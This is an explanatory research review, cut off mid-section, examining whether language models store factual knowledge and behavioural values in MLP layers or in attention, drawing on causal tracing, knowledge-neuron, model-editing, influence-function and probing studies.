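# How looking only at MLP layers shapes conclusions about where language models keep knowledge and values

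## What does it mean to look only at MLP layers, and why is it so common?

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It does this using a stack of blocks with the same structure, each containing an attention layer and an MLP layer. The attention layer moves information between token positions. The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron; many papers write "feed-forward layer" or FFN) transforms the vector at each position separately.

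Researchers have spent years trying to find out where in this stack a model stores what it learned in training, and how to change it. Much of that work measures or modifies only the MLP layers, a choice this report calls the MLP-only restriction. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the most popular methods for editing facts in a model (ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit) update only MLP weights. The restriction also appears in tools that trace a model's behaviour back to its training data, in detectors that read a model's internal state, and in forms of fine-tuning that use little compute. Whether it does any harm depends on what attention contributes and on what people mean when they ask where a model stores something, which varies.

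### One block, step by step

The model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at every token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and every layer reads from it through a linear projection and adds its output back. We write xᵢ for the stream at position i as it enters a block.

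Attention comes first. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head has four weight matrices. Three of them produce a query, a key and a value vector at every position:

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ,  kⱼ = W_K xⱼ,  vⱼ = W_V xⱼ

The head takes the dot product of the query at position i with the key at each position j up to and including i, and a function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights Aᵢⱼ that sum to one. The head then averages the value vectors with those weights. Its fourth matrix, the output projection W_O, maps the average back to the width of the stream. Summed over all heads, the layer's output is

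aᵢ = Σ(heads) W_O (Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ)

An attention head's query and key projections determine which positions it copies from, while its value and output projections determine what it copies and in what form.

Then the MLP takes the updated vector at the same position, multiplies it by an input projection, applies a nonlinear function f to each resulting number (ReLU, for instance, which replaces negative numbers with zero) and multiplies by an output projection:

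mᵢ = W_out f(W_in (xᵢ + aᵢ))

The next block receives xᵢ + aᵢ + mᵢ. Apart from a normalisation step that rescales each layer's input, these are the update equations in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced ROME. The outputs of f are the MLP's neurons. Newer models add a third matrix, a gate, and compute W_out((W_up y) ⊙ f(W_gate y)), where y is the MLP's input and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

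Because attention and MLP outputs are added together, an MLP's input already includes whatever attention has moved to that position, in this block and in all earlier ones. In the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the MLP at "of" can use information about the Space Needle only if an attention head has moved it there. A method that records only MLP activations therefore captures the result of this transfer but doesn't show how it happened.

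### The MLP as a lookup table

The idea that MLP layers in particular hold what a model knows owes a lot to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They started from a piece of algebra. Written out neuron by neuron, an ungated MLP computes

MLP(x) = Σₙ f(kₙ · x) uₙ

where kₙ is row n of the input matrix and uₙ is column n of the output matrix. That looks like a lookup table. Each row is a pattern to compare the input with, and the better the match, the more of the corresponding column the layer writes into the stream. Geva and colleagues call the rows keys and the columns values, as in a database. (Neither word has anything to do with attention's key and value projections, or with values in the moral sense.)

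The algebra holds for any MLP of this form, trained or not, so finding out what training puts into the table requires examining a trained model. Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, drew ten neurons at random from each layer, and collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns in the passages. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered 65 to 80 percent of the passages. One neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 responded to text about television shows. The patterns up to layer 9 were mostly shallow, like the "substitutes" one, and those in higher layers were mostly topics.

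The evidence on the output side is weaker. If a column holds the content that belongs to its row's pattern, the token it promotes most should be the one that actually comes next in the neuron's top passage. In layers 1 to 10 this almost never happened. From layer 11 on, agreement rose to 3.5 percent. That is well above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance, so there is a real link, but for the great majority of neurons this test found no simple match between the input pattern and the next token. Single neurons also have limited influence on a layer's prediction. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's neurons, and in at least about 68 percent of cases the layer's top prediction matched none of its neurons' top predictions.

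People who cite this work for the claim that facts live in MLPs can easily forget two limits. First, "ends with 'substitutes'" is a pattern in text, which is quite different from a fact about the world. Second, the experiments covered only feed-forward layers, so they make it reasonable to read an MLP as a memory but cannot show whether attention is one too.

Meng and colleagues adopted a different version of this reading, in which the whole output matrix is the memory and each fact is spread over many neurons. The difference matters for editing, and more recent theory favours their version. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) constructed MLP weights by formula, without training, and proved that the number of facts such an MLP can hold grows as W/log W for W weights, which is the best any design can do up to a constant factor. They also showed that a transformer block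 can retrieve these facts if the right answer scores far enough above the alternatives. This margin is needed because attention gives the MLP a noisy version of the query. These results show that an MLP can store facts very efficiently, but Garcia and colleagues take the premise that trained models use MLPs as their fact store from earlier work.

### Stored in, mediated by, best changed at

Knowledge here means factual associations that a model can produce without finding them in the prompt, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. Values means behavioural dispositions, such as refusing harmful requests or showing a persona trait. Asking where either one is can mean asking about storage, or which weights hold the information as a result of training. Under Garcia and colleagues' strict definition, a network stores a set of facts if, for every key it receives, its output has a larger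 dot product with the right answer's vector than with any other answer's.

It can also be a question about mediation, meaning which components carry the information towards the output while the model runs, whether or not their weights hold it. Or it can be an engineering question about where a change would have the most effect on the target and do the least damage elsewhere.

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a model with three blocks completes "The capital of Norway is" with "Oslo". At the position of "Norway", the MLP in block 1 detects the country, looks up its capital and adds a vector for "Oslo" to the stream. In block 2, an attention head copies that vector to the position of "is", where the model produces the next token. The head's weights contain nothing specific to Norway, and the same head copies the vector for "Paris" when the country is France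 and for "Lima" when it is Peru. The MLP in block 3 contributes nothing on this prompt.

The MLP in block 1 stores the fact, and both that MLP and the head in block 2 mediate it. Setting the head's output to zero removes the answer, even though the head doesn't store the fact. Suppose we want the model to answer "Bergen" instead. Changing what the MLP in block 1 retrieves for Norway would also change what it retrieves for some other countries, because it stores so many that Norway's key is a weighted mix of other countries' keys. But block 3 has a spare neuron. We can make it fire when "Oslo" arrives at the end of a question about capitals, and write "Bergen" minus "Oslo". The model then gives the new answer, and its answers for every other country stay the same. The best place for this edit is therefore a layer that neither stored nor mediated the original fact, which remains in block 1.

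The field's standard tools address different questions in this list. Patching replaces an internal activation with the one from another run and records how the output changes. Causal tracing, the technique behind ROME, is a form of patching. Knockout removes a component's contribution to see what the model loses, usually by setting that contribution to zero, as *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does. Patching and knockout both measure mediation, and both would detect the copying head in the example.

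A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. The one in *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of medical hallucinations, is a single linear layer on top of MLP neurons. A successful probe shows that information can be read at some location, which is weaker than any of the three senses, because the probe could read "Oslo" from the stream in a block that doesn't use that information. A steering vector is a direction added to activations to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. *DPN-LE* (2026) computes this vector as the difference between a model's mean activations on text high in a personality trait and on text low in it. Successful steering shows something about where a change works.

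Real models show the same kind of gap as the toy. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that the model GPT-J gets right, used causal tracing to measure how much each MLP layer mattered for each fact, and then edited the facts with ROME at various layers. If tracing identified the best place to edit a fact, edits should work better at layers where that fact's tracing effect is strong. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8 percent. ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer they tried except the last. Hase and colleagues write about where facts are "stored", but causal tracing patches activations, so it measures what this report calls mediation.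 Their results separate mediation from the best place to make a change, and leave open where facts are stored.

Evidence from editing also suggests that successfully changing a fact at one site doesn't show that the fact is stored there. According to *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), ROME and MEMIT edits succeed because they draw excessive attention to the edited site, which suppresses the other pathways to the old fact without erasing them.

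For values, the most telling case comes from attention heads. An earlier method used probes to select 16 of a model's 1,024 heads as the location of truthfulness. Steering those heads made the model more truthful, while steering random heads did little. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) replaced the simple steering vectors with optimised edits, and random sets of 16 heads then often did as well as the selected ones. The paper also tested 24 heads one at a time. Five of them were each as effective as the selected set, and the probe had not done well on any of those five. So even a localised edit that works perfectly is weak evidence that the behaviour is located there. The same reasoning applies to edits in MLP layers.

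### Four times as many weights

MLP layers also have the advantage of size. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, gives the dimensions of its 8-billion-parameter model: a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, 14,336 neurons per MLP, and 32 attention heads that share 8 sets of key and value projections. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists the same dimensions for Llama-3.1-8B and adds that each head is 128 wide and that the layers have no bias terms. These figures are enough to count the weights in one block.

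| Matrices | Size | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Query and output projections | 2 × 4,096 × 4,096 | 33.6 million |
| Key and value projections | 2 × 4,096 × 1,024 | 8.4 million |
| Attention, total | | 41.9 million |
| MLP, total (gate, up and output) | 3 × 4,096 × 14,336 | 176.2 million |

The MLP has 4.2 times as many weights as the attention layer, or 81 percent of their combined total. The ratio was two to one in the older design that Geva and colleagues studied. It has since doubled because gating added a matrix to the MLP and sharing keys and values made the attention layer smaller.

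If every weight in the block mattered equally, any measure that adds up over weights would still credit the MLP with 81 percent of the effect. A search for predictive units also favors the MLP, because it can choose among 14,336 MLP neurons but only 4,096 output values from the attention heads, and more candidates mean more chances of finding a good one. We should therefore expect to find that the MLP accounts for most of an effect even if its individual weights and neurons are no more important than their counterparts in attention.

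Correcting for size can shrink or reverse the MLPs' lead over attention. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that in a small test model, attention had 25 percent of the analysed parameters and 14.5 percent of the measured influence. The MLPs therefore had nearly six times as much influence as attention in total, but only about twice as much per parameter, so size explains only part of their lead in that model.

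*Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) intervened on the whole output of MLP and attention layers in fine-tuned models, and found that MLPs accounted for 58.4 percent of the effect and attention for 41.6 percent. In a model with Llama's proportions, attention would then have three times as much effect per weight. Dividing by the number of weights is hard to dispute for measurements on the weights themselves, but it's debatable whether it is fair here, because both layers write a single vector of the same width into the residual stream and the intervention acts on that vector.

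### Why researchers leave attention out

Some researchers leave out the MLP half of the block instead. Elhage and colleagues worked on toy models with only attention layers, and one reason they gave was that they had had much less success understanding MLP layers. In both kinds of work, what researchers can analyse has shaped what they study. The reasons for looking only at MLP layers differ somewhat between the four families of methods that do so.

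In editing, the attraction is linear algebra. Treat the output matrix W as a memory that maps keys to contents, and collect the existing keys as the columns of a matrix K. To insert a new pair (k′, v′) while disturbing the old ones as little as possible, Meng and colleagues set

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k′)ᵀ, with C = KKᵀ and Λ = (v′ − Wk′) / (k′ᵀC⁻¹k′)

Multiplying W′ by k′ gives exactly v′, as intended. The factor C⁻¹ steers the change away from directions that other keys use heavily, and estimating C takes only one pass over a sample of Wikipedia text. Finding a good v′ still takes some optimisation, but the weight change itself is a single formula. The derivation works for any matrix that multiplies a vector, not just those in MLPs. Liu and colleagues apply the same least-squares approach to attention's output projection, with the heads' combined result as the key. The algebra therefore explains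 how looking only at MLP layers became common better than it justifies the practice.

In attribution, which uses influence functions to estimate how a training example affects a model's output, the main reasons for looking only at MLP layers are computing time and their share of the parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) restricts itself to MLP weights for simplicity, noting that they make up the majority of parameters and that Meng and colleagues had located facts there. It acknowledges that this "probably misses some patterns of influence". *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a technical reason, which is that EK-FAC, the approximation it uses, has no proper definition for attention layers. However, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected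 Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* does apply EK-FAC to attention parameters. Leaving those parameters out cut one computing time from 3.6 to 2.6 seconds and lowered the accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523.

Probing studies tend to cite precedent for looking only at MLP layers. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that predict when a model is about to make something up, and searched only feed-forward layers, following setups in earlier work. In Mistral-7B, a probe on 0.035 percent of the neurons detected wrong answers to trivia questions with 78.4 percent accuracy, compared with 61.7 percent for a probe on the same number of random neurons. A re-examination, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), confirmed that such neurons predict hallucinations and that suppressing them changes the model's accuracy. It found no support for the claim that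 these neurons are the only site of hallucination, because the selection procedure picks representatives from larger groups of correlated neurons.

The last family is adapters, which are small trainable additions, usually of a kind called LoRA, to the weights of an otherwise frozen model. *LoRA-Augmented Generation (LAG) for Knowledge-Intensive Language Tasks* (2025) puts its task adapters on the attention projections and its knowledge adapters on the MLP projections, and cites Geva and colleagues to justify the MLP placement. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) cites the same work but also compares the placements. Adapters on the MLP alone beat adapters on attention alone by 0.02 to 0.09 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, and in most settings they also beat adapters on both. This result is a much better reason than a citation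 for putting knowledge adapters on the MLP, but it only shows where a change works.

The restriction to MLP layers has also spread from knowledge to values through citation. In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) steer a model's personality through its MLP neurons. They write as background that "knowledge, such as personality" is stored in specific feed-forward neurons, citing a 2022 paper by Dai and colleagues that traced factual knowledge to such neurons. The steering works well, averaging 9.59 out of 10 on a benchmark of personality expression, almost level with fine-tuning at 9.61. But that score measures the effect of changing those neurons, not whether personality is stored there, so the claim about storage still depends on a paper about facts.

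## What did the experiments that pointed to MLP layers measure?

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea that particular neurons store particular facts, which Wei and colleagues later extended to personality. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to argue that facts are stored in the middle MLP layers. Researchers who look only at MLP layers tend to cite one or both of these papers. Both papers measured mediation in models that were small by today's standards, and Dai and colleagues did not examine attention.

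### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues studied BERT, a model that fills in a missing word using the text on both sides of it. Their version has 12 blocks with 3,072 MLP neurons each. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they gave every MLP neuron at the blank a score:

Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ (∂P(αw̄)/∂w) dα

w̄ is the neuron's normal activation, and P(αw̄) is the probability of the right answer when the experimenters fix the activation at a fraction α of w̄. In practice, they approximated the integral with a sum over 20 steps. Computed exactly, the expression equals P(w̄) − P(0), so the score is a gradient-based estimate of how much that probability drops when that one neuron is set to zero.

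A high-scoring neuron might respond to wording or grammar and have little to do with the fact. To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues wrote each fact in about nine ways on average and kept only the neurons that scored highly on most of the versions. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared an average of 1.23 neurons, while two facts about different relations shared 0.09.

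Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent. These are relative changes, so about seven tenths of the original probability remained when the neurons were set to zero. The direction of the effect was expected, because the method had selected neurons whose removal lowers the right answer's probability. Better evidence comes from text that wasn't used to select the neurons. Dai and colleagues collected sentences from web searches that mention both the subject and the answer, and blanked out the answer. The neurons' average activation on these sentences was 0.485, compared with 0.019 on sentences collected for the subject alone.

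Most of the neurons that Dai and colleagues identified were in BERT's top layers. They could only have found neurons in MLPs, because they started from the hypothesis that MLPs store facts and scored only MLP neurons.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues compared MLPs with attention. They took 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) gets right and ran the prompt for each fact in three ways.

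1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The experimenters record every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the subject's token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first block. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings. On average this cut the probability of the right answer from 27.0 percent to about 8.5 percent.
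3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but at one place in the network they put back the activation from the clean run and let the rest of the computation continue.

The indirect effect of an activation h on the answer o is the probability that restoring it brings back:

IE(h) = P_restored(o) − P_corrupted(o)

The gap between the clean and corrupted runs, called the total effect, averaged 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the MLP or attention output of a single layer had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored these outputs in ten neighbouring layers at a time.

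| Restored activation | Position | Average indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 15 | Last subject token | 8.7 points |
| MLP outputs, ten layers around layer 17 | Last subject token | 6.6 points |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last subject token | 1.6 points |
| Attention outputs, ten layers around layer 32 | Last token of the prompt | 8.0 points |

The discovery was the peak at the last subject token. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its computation at "Needle" can't use the later words that specify which fact about the Space Needle is needed. That computation still affects the answer, mostly through the MLPs, whose effect was four times that of attention.

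The last row, which tends to get less notice, shows that attention at the end of the prompt had a larger average effect than the MLPs had at the subject. Meng and colleagues found this unsurprising, since the model has to produce its answer at that position, and they read it as attention copying a fact that the MLPs had already retrieved. That reading is plausible, but it means that the size of an indirect effect doesn't by itself show where a fact is stored. If it did, the larger effect would be evidence that facts are stored in attention.

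### The severing test and the hypothesis

A clean vector in a low layer could help either because it already contains the answer or because later MLPs compute the answer from it. To distinguish these explanations, Meng and colleagues restored the residual stream again while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring higher layers worked nearly as well as before. The low layers thus depend on MLPs further up to process the subject, and the MLPs have finished this processing by the upper layers. When the researchers held attention at its corrupted values instead, they saw no such pattern.

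From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed the localized factual association hypothesis, which places the recall of a fact in the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject. In this account, those MLPs receive a representation of the subject and add properties the model has memorised about it. Attention in higher layers then copies the accumulated result to the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. They took the success of ROME's rank-one edits at this site as confirmation that facts are stored there, although Hase and colleagues later showed that tracing is a poor guide to where edits succeed.

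The paper makes its case for MLPs more tentatively in the appendix than in the main text, and leaves some room for attention. The decisive token was sometimes the first word of the subject's name, as with "Windows" in "Windows Media Player" and, for the most part, "Madame" in the example about the death of Madame de Montesson. In the larger models GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first layers had a more visible effect at the last subject token than in GPT-2. Meng and colleagues suggested that attention parameters might play a larger part in storing facts in these models. They also offered a more mundane explanation, that a model with fewer layers has to gather the subject's name more quickly.

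### How much depends on the patching choices

Causal tracing requires choosing how to corrupt the prompt, what to measure and how many layers to restore at once. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) varied all three on GPT-2 XL.

Zhang and Nanda also compared corrupting the prompt with noise to swapping its subject for a similar one, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". On 145 pairs of prompts, the MLP peak in the middle layers was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped subjects, where it hardly stood out. They suspect that noise puts the network into states that never arise on ordinary text, and have some evidence from another task. GPT-2 Small has attention heads that copy the right name at the end of sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". On clean prompts,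 these heads put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". With noise, they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other, so the noise disrupted the mechanism as well as removing information. Still, Zhang and Nanda don't call the results with noise illusory, and on addition and subtraction in GPT-J, swapping gave the sharper peak.

The choice of measure matters most for the claim about the last subject token. Meng and colleagues used the probability of the right answer. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome". A component that raises every city's score equally does not change this difference. With noise, the original kind of corruption, the MLPs' summed effect at the last subject token was 1.74 times their effect at the subject's middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 0.77 times when measured by logit difference.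 The last token therefore led only when probability was the measure. With swaps, the ratio fell from 4.33 to 1.22.

Restoring several layers together also gives a higher peak than restoring them one at a time and adding up the effects. Zhang and Nanda found that the summed effects had only a weak peak, and that joint restoration made it 1.40 times as high for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The layers might compute something together that none computes alone, which would fit the idea that properties accumulate across the middle layers. Or the higher peak may be an artefact of the method, if restoring a block simply keeps corrupted information from flowing through it.

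These results weaken the claims about layer and token more than the claim about MLPs. Zhang and Nanda patched only MLPs in their experiments on facts, so their results don't show whether attention would appear more important with swapped subjects.

### Facts or patterns of words?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, asked whether the knowledge-neuron method finds anything specific to facts. They applied it to grammar, using sentences in which BERT has to choose a singular word ("this" or "that") or a plural one ("these" or "those") to match a noun. The method found one neuron for the singular and another for the plural. It found the same plural neuron for every noun they paired with "these" or "those". Both neurons were in the same upper layers as the neurons for facts, and the grammatical patterns were about as localised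 as the factual ones.

Niu and colleagues argue that such neurons hold "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. For example, suppressing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely. That word often comes before plural nouns but doesn't require one ("scattered rioting" is fine), so the neuron seems to reflect word co-occurrence more than a grammatical rule. Suppression reversed the model's choice in at most 5.2 percent of the test sentences.

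Part of this dispute is about what "knowledge" means. Niu and colleagues expect knowledge of a fact to work in both directions. After an edit that makes Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy", which they count as a failure. If knowing a fact only means being able to produce it unprompted, a one-way association is enough, and Meng and colleagues had already said that their edits work in one direction. The definition of knowledge doesn't explain the 5.2 percent result as easily. If removing the supposed site of some information almost never changes the output, much of what determines the output must be elsewhere, in other MLP neurons or in attention.

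Two papers also give reasons to doubt that each fact has its own fixed neurons. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) reports that exceptions to this assumption are widespread and proposes that the relevant neurons depend on the query. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, reran the attribution method on the last MLP of GPT-2 Small with 20 prompts. Eight neurons each ranked in the top 20 by attribution for at least 16 of the prompts, although the answers were as different as "Jupiter" and "Au". Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points.

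Balogh concludes that these neurons route information rather than store it. However, the attribution formula implies that zeroing any one neuron with a positive score should lower the probability, so the rise needs an explanation, such as strong interactions among the 20 neurons. Dai and colleagues also kept far fewer neurons per fact after comparing paraphrases, and they studied BERT, for which Balogh leaves the question open. Balogh's study is small and covers only one layer, but it shows that results from BERT don't automatically carry over to other models.

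### From mediation to storage

Later papers often cite this work as evidence about storage. Garcia and colleagues call it strong evidence that MLPs are "a locus of factual storage", which allows for other locations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) places the learning of factual connections "primarily in the MLP layers". Methods that edit or measure only MLPs go further in practice, because they leave out whatever attention stores.

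The experiments don't establish that the MLPs store the fact. Restoring an MLP's output also restores whatever the MLP computed from information supplied by earlier attention layers. Suppose an early attention head at "Needle" attended to "Space" and wrote a vector that weakly encodes Seattle, which the MLPs then amplified. Restoring the MLP outputs would bring back the answer in that case too. This isn't the most likely explanation for GPT-2 XL, because restoring attention at the same token had only a quarter of the effect. MLP storage is a reasonable explanation of the data, but it is an inference from mediation, and the data don't rule out other explanations.

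A successful edit to an MLP layer doesn't show that the layer stores the fact. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) found that patching a single direction inside an MLP's activations could push a model strongly towards a false completion, while patching the whole activation had no such effect. A rank-one edit is approximately a patch of this single-direction kind. According to the paper, such edits should therefore exist in many MLP layers, including layers that have nothing to do with recalling the fact.

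### What later experiments confirmed

The finding that MLPs at the subject mediate factual recall has held up well in GPT-type models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reproduced it there but found a larger effect for early attention layers in Qwen models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) found the early MLP site in a Llama model, a Qwen model and two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, which fill in a row of blanks over several steps. The effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. Among facts that the models predicted with similar confidence, LLaDA's peak was 18 to 57 percent as high as Llama's.

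Park and Jo kept the noise and the ten-layer windows, so Zhang and Nanda's reservations also apply to Park and Jo's tracing. For the two diffusion models, they added a knockout test and a gradient-based score, and both ranked the layers much as tracing did (correlations of 0.90 to 0.98). This agreement supports the tracing results about which layers matter, and the gradient score was also highest at the last subject token. Both checks covered only MLP outputs, so they do not help compare MLP layers with attention.

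Even a solid result for an MLP layer can leave open which part of the layer matters. Many recent models replace each MLP with a set of smaller ones, called experts, and send each token through only a few. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) traced facts in two such models, patching at the last token of the prompt. In Qwen3, which uses 8 of 128 experts per token, one expert accounted for about half of the effect of the best layer. In Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8, the expert they singled out had no more effect than others in its layer, and only the pair that processed the token stood out. Lu and colleagues say that such effects do not identify where knowledge is stored.

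The severing test has held up less well. In Qwen models, Choe and colleagues found that restoring early attention had a large effect but severing it changed little, while knocking attention out did reduce recall. They conclude that severing fails to suppress attention's influence. The test's design gives a reason to expect this. Restoring a clean vector at one position gives the MLP there a clean input, so holding the MLP's output at its corrupted value removes the effect of that input. Attention also draws on the subject's other tokens, which are still noisy, so its output is already partly corrupted and severing it removes less. The lack of change when Meng and colleagues severed attention in GPT-2 XL was therefore weaker evidence against attention than it seemed.

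## Do attention layers also hold facts?

An attention head's value and output projections are learned weight matrices, like those in MLP layers, so the architecture allows them to store facts. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, some of them appear to do so. Yet transformers are commonly described as using attention to move information between positions and MLPs to recall facts. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) still explains factual recall this way.

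### Recall in three steps

Mor Geva, who led the study of MLPs as lookup tables, later led one on how a model retrieves a fact while it runs. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, took about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J that the model completes correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). They describe recall as three steps:

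1. At the last token of the subject, early MLP layers add many attributes of the subject to the residual stream.
2. Information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject's vector.

To see what the stream contains at the last subject token, they converted it into scores for every token in the vocabulary and took the top 50. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2 XL, these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They then calculated the share of the 50 that also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share, called the attributes rate, rose to nearly 50 percent in the upper layers. Zeroing the MLP outputs at that token in ten consecutive early layers cut this rate by about 88 percent, while zeroing the attention outputs in the same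 way cut it by less than 30 percent. The first step is therefore good evidence for the usual view of MLPs, at least in GPT-2 XL.

For the other two steps, they stopped the last token from attending to chosen positions over several neighbouring layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35 to 45 percent. This second effect peaked in earlier layers, so information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject.

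Geva and colleagues also recorded which layers write the answer at the last token. They counted an extraction event whenever a layer's output promoted the model's final answer more than any other token. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer did this for 68.2 percent of prompts, and at least one MLP layer did for 31.3 percent.

These heads do more than the copying head in the Oslo example. Just before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens that the subject's vector promotes, and the attention layer's output moved it to first place. Extraction also depends on earlier processing by the MLPs. When the researchers replaced the subject vectors used by the attention layers with ones from early in the network, the extraction rate fell by up to half.

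### Heads with facts in their weights

A head could do all this without storing any facts, if it had learned a general way to select, say, the company from a vector full of attributes. To look for storage, Geva and colleagues examined the weights themselves. The product W_O W_V determines what a head writes when it attends to a given vector. If the columns of E are the token embeddings, then

G = Eᵀ W_O W_V E

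is a table with one row and one column per vocabulary token. The entry in row a and column s is the strength with which the head promotes token a when it attends to token s.

They checked whether any head had the answer among its ten highest entries for any of the subject's tokens. They found such a head for 30.2 percent of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 percent in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, these mappings came from 150 of the 1,200 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and the most frequent heads each held hundreds of mappings.

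This is the most direct evidence that attention weights in a trained language model hold facts, but it has weaknesses. Heads in the upper layers read vectors that many earlier layers have changed, so applying their weights to raw embeddings is only an approximation, as Geva and colleagues acknowledge. For most extraction events, they found no such mapping. The embeddings also already hold some attributes. Among a subject's tokens, the best embedding had an average attributes rate of 19.3 percent in GPT-2 XL, so a head might sometimes amplify an association that the embedding stores.

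Other heads seem to hold less specific knowledge. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes relation heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the relation and largely ignore the subject. In a prompt about a country's capital, such a head would promote many capitals at once, whatever the country. This explains why wrong answers of the right type often appear among a model's top predictions. Patching the strongest relation heads did not reduce performance on average, which supports the claim that they don't depend on the subject. Preliminary results suggest that this is less true of larger models.

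### Knowledge circuits

Yao and colleagues searched for the parts of a model that produce a fact without deciding in advance between attention and MLPs. They treated the model as a graph whose nodes are the input, every attention head, every MLP and the output. An edge is the contribution that one node makes to a later node's input. They set the edges to zero one at a time and scored each by the effect on the right answer o:

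S(e) = log P(o) − log P_without e(o)

Edges that scored below a threshold were dropped, and the remaining graph is what they call a knowledge circuit.

In GPT-2 Medium, the circuits made up less than a tenth of the graph. On the facts used to build them, the full model had the right answer among its top ten predictions 98 percent of the time, and the circuits alone did 73 percent of the time. On other facts of the same kinds, the circuits did slightly better than the full model (47 against 44 percent), while random circuits of the same size never succeeded. Individual circuits varied widely around these averages. The circuit for the colour of a fruit's inside kept a fifth of the model's performance on the facts used to build it. The circuit for capital cities kept all of it, but neither that circuit nor the full model got any capitals outside that set right.

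The circuits contained MLPs, relation heads and what Yao and colleagues call mover heads, which carry information from the subject to the end of the prompt. The important components were spread over many layers in GPT-2 and more concentrated in TinyLlama, a small model with Llama's architecture. When a model gave a false answer, the circuit had no effective mover head or the mover head selected the wrong information. A model can therefore get a fact wrong because of attention, even if its MLPs store the fact correctly. But being in a circuit is evidence that a component mediates the answer, and doesn't show whether the component stores the fact.

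### Three tests on 17 models

So far the evidence comes mostly from GPT models. Choe and colleagues compared attention with MLPs in five GPT models, three LLaMA models, five Qwen2.5 models and four DeepSeek-R1 distillations (Qwen or LLaMA models trained further on R1's output). For each model, they used 100 facts that the model gets right, drawn from CounterFact, the dataset Meng and colleagues built for ROME.

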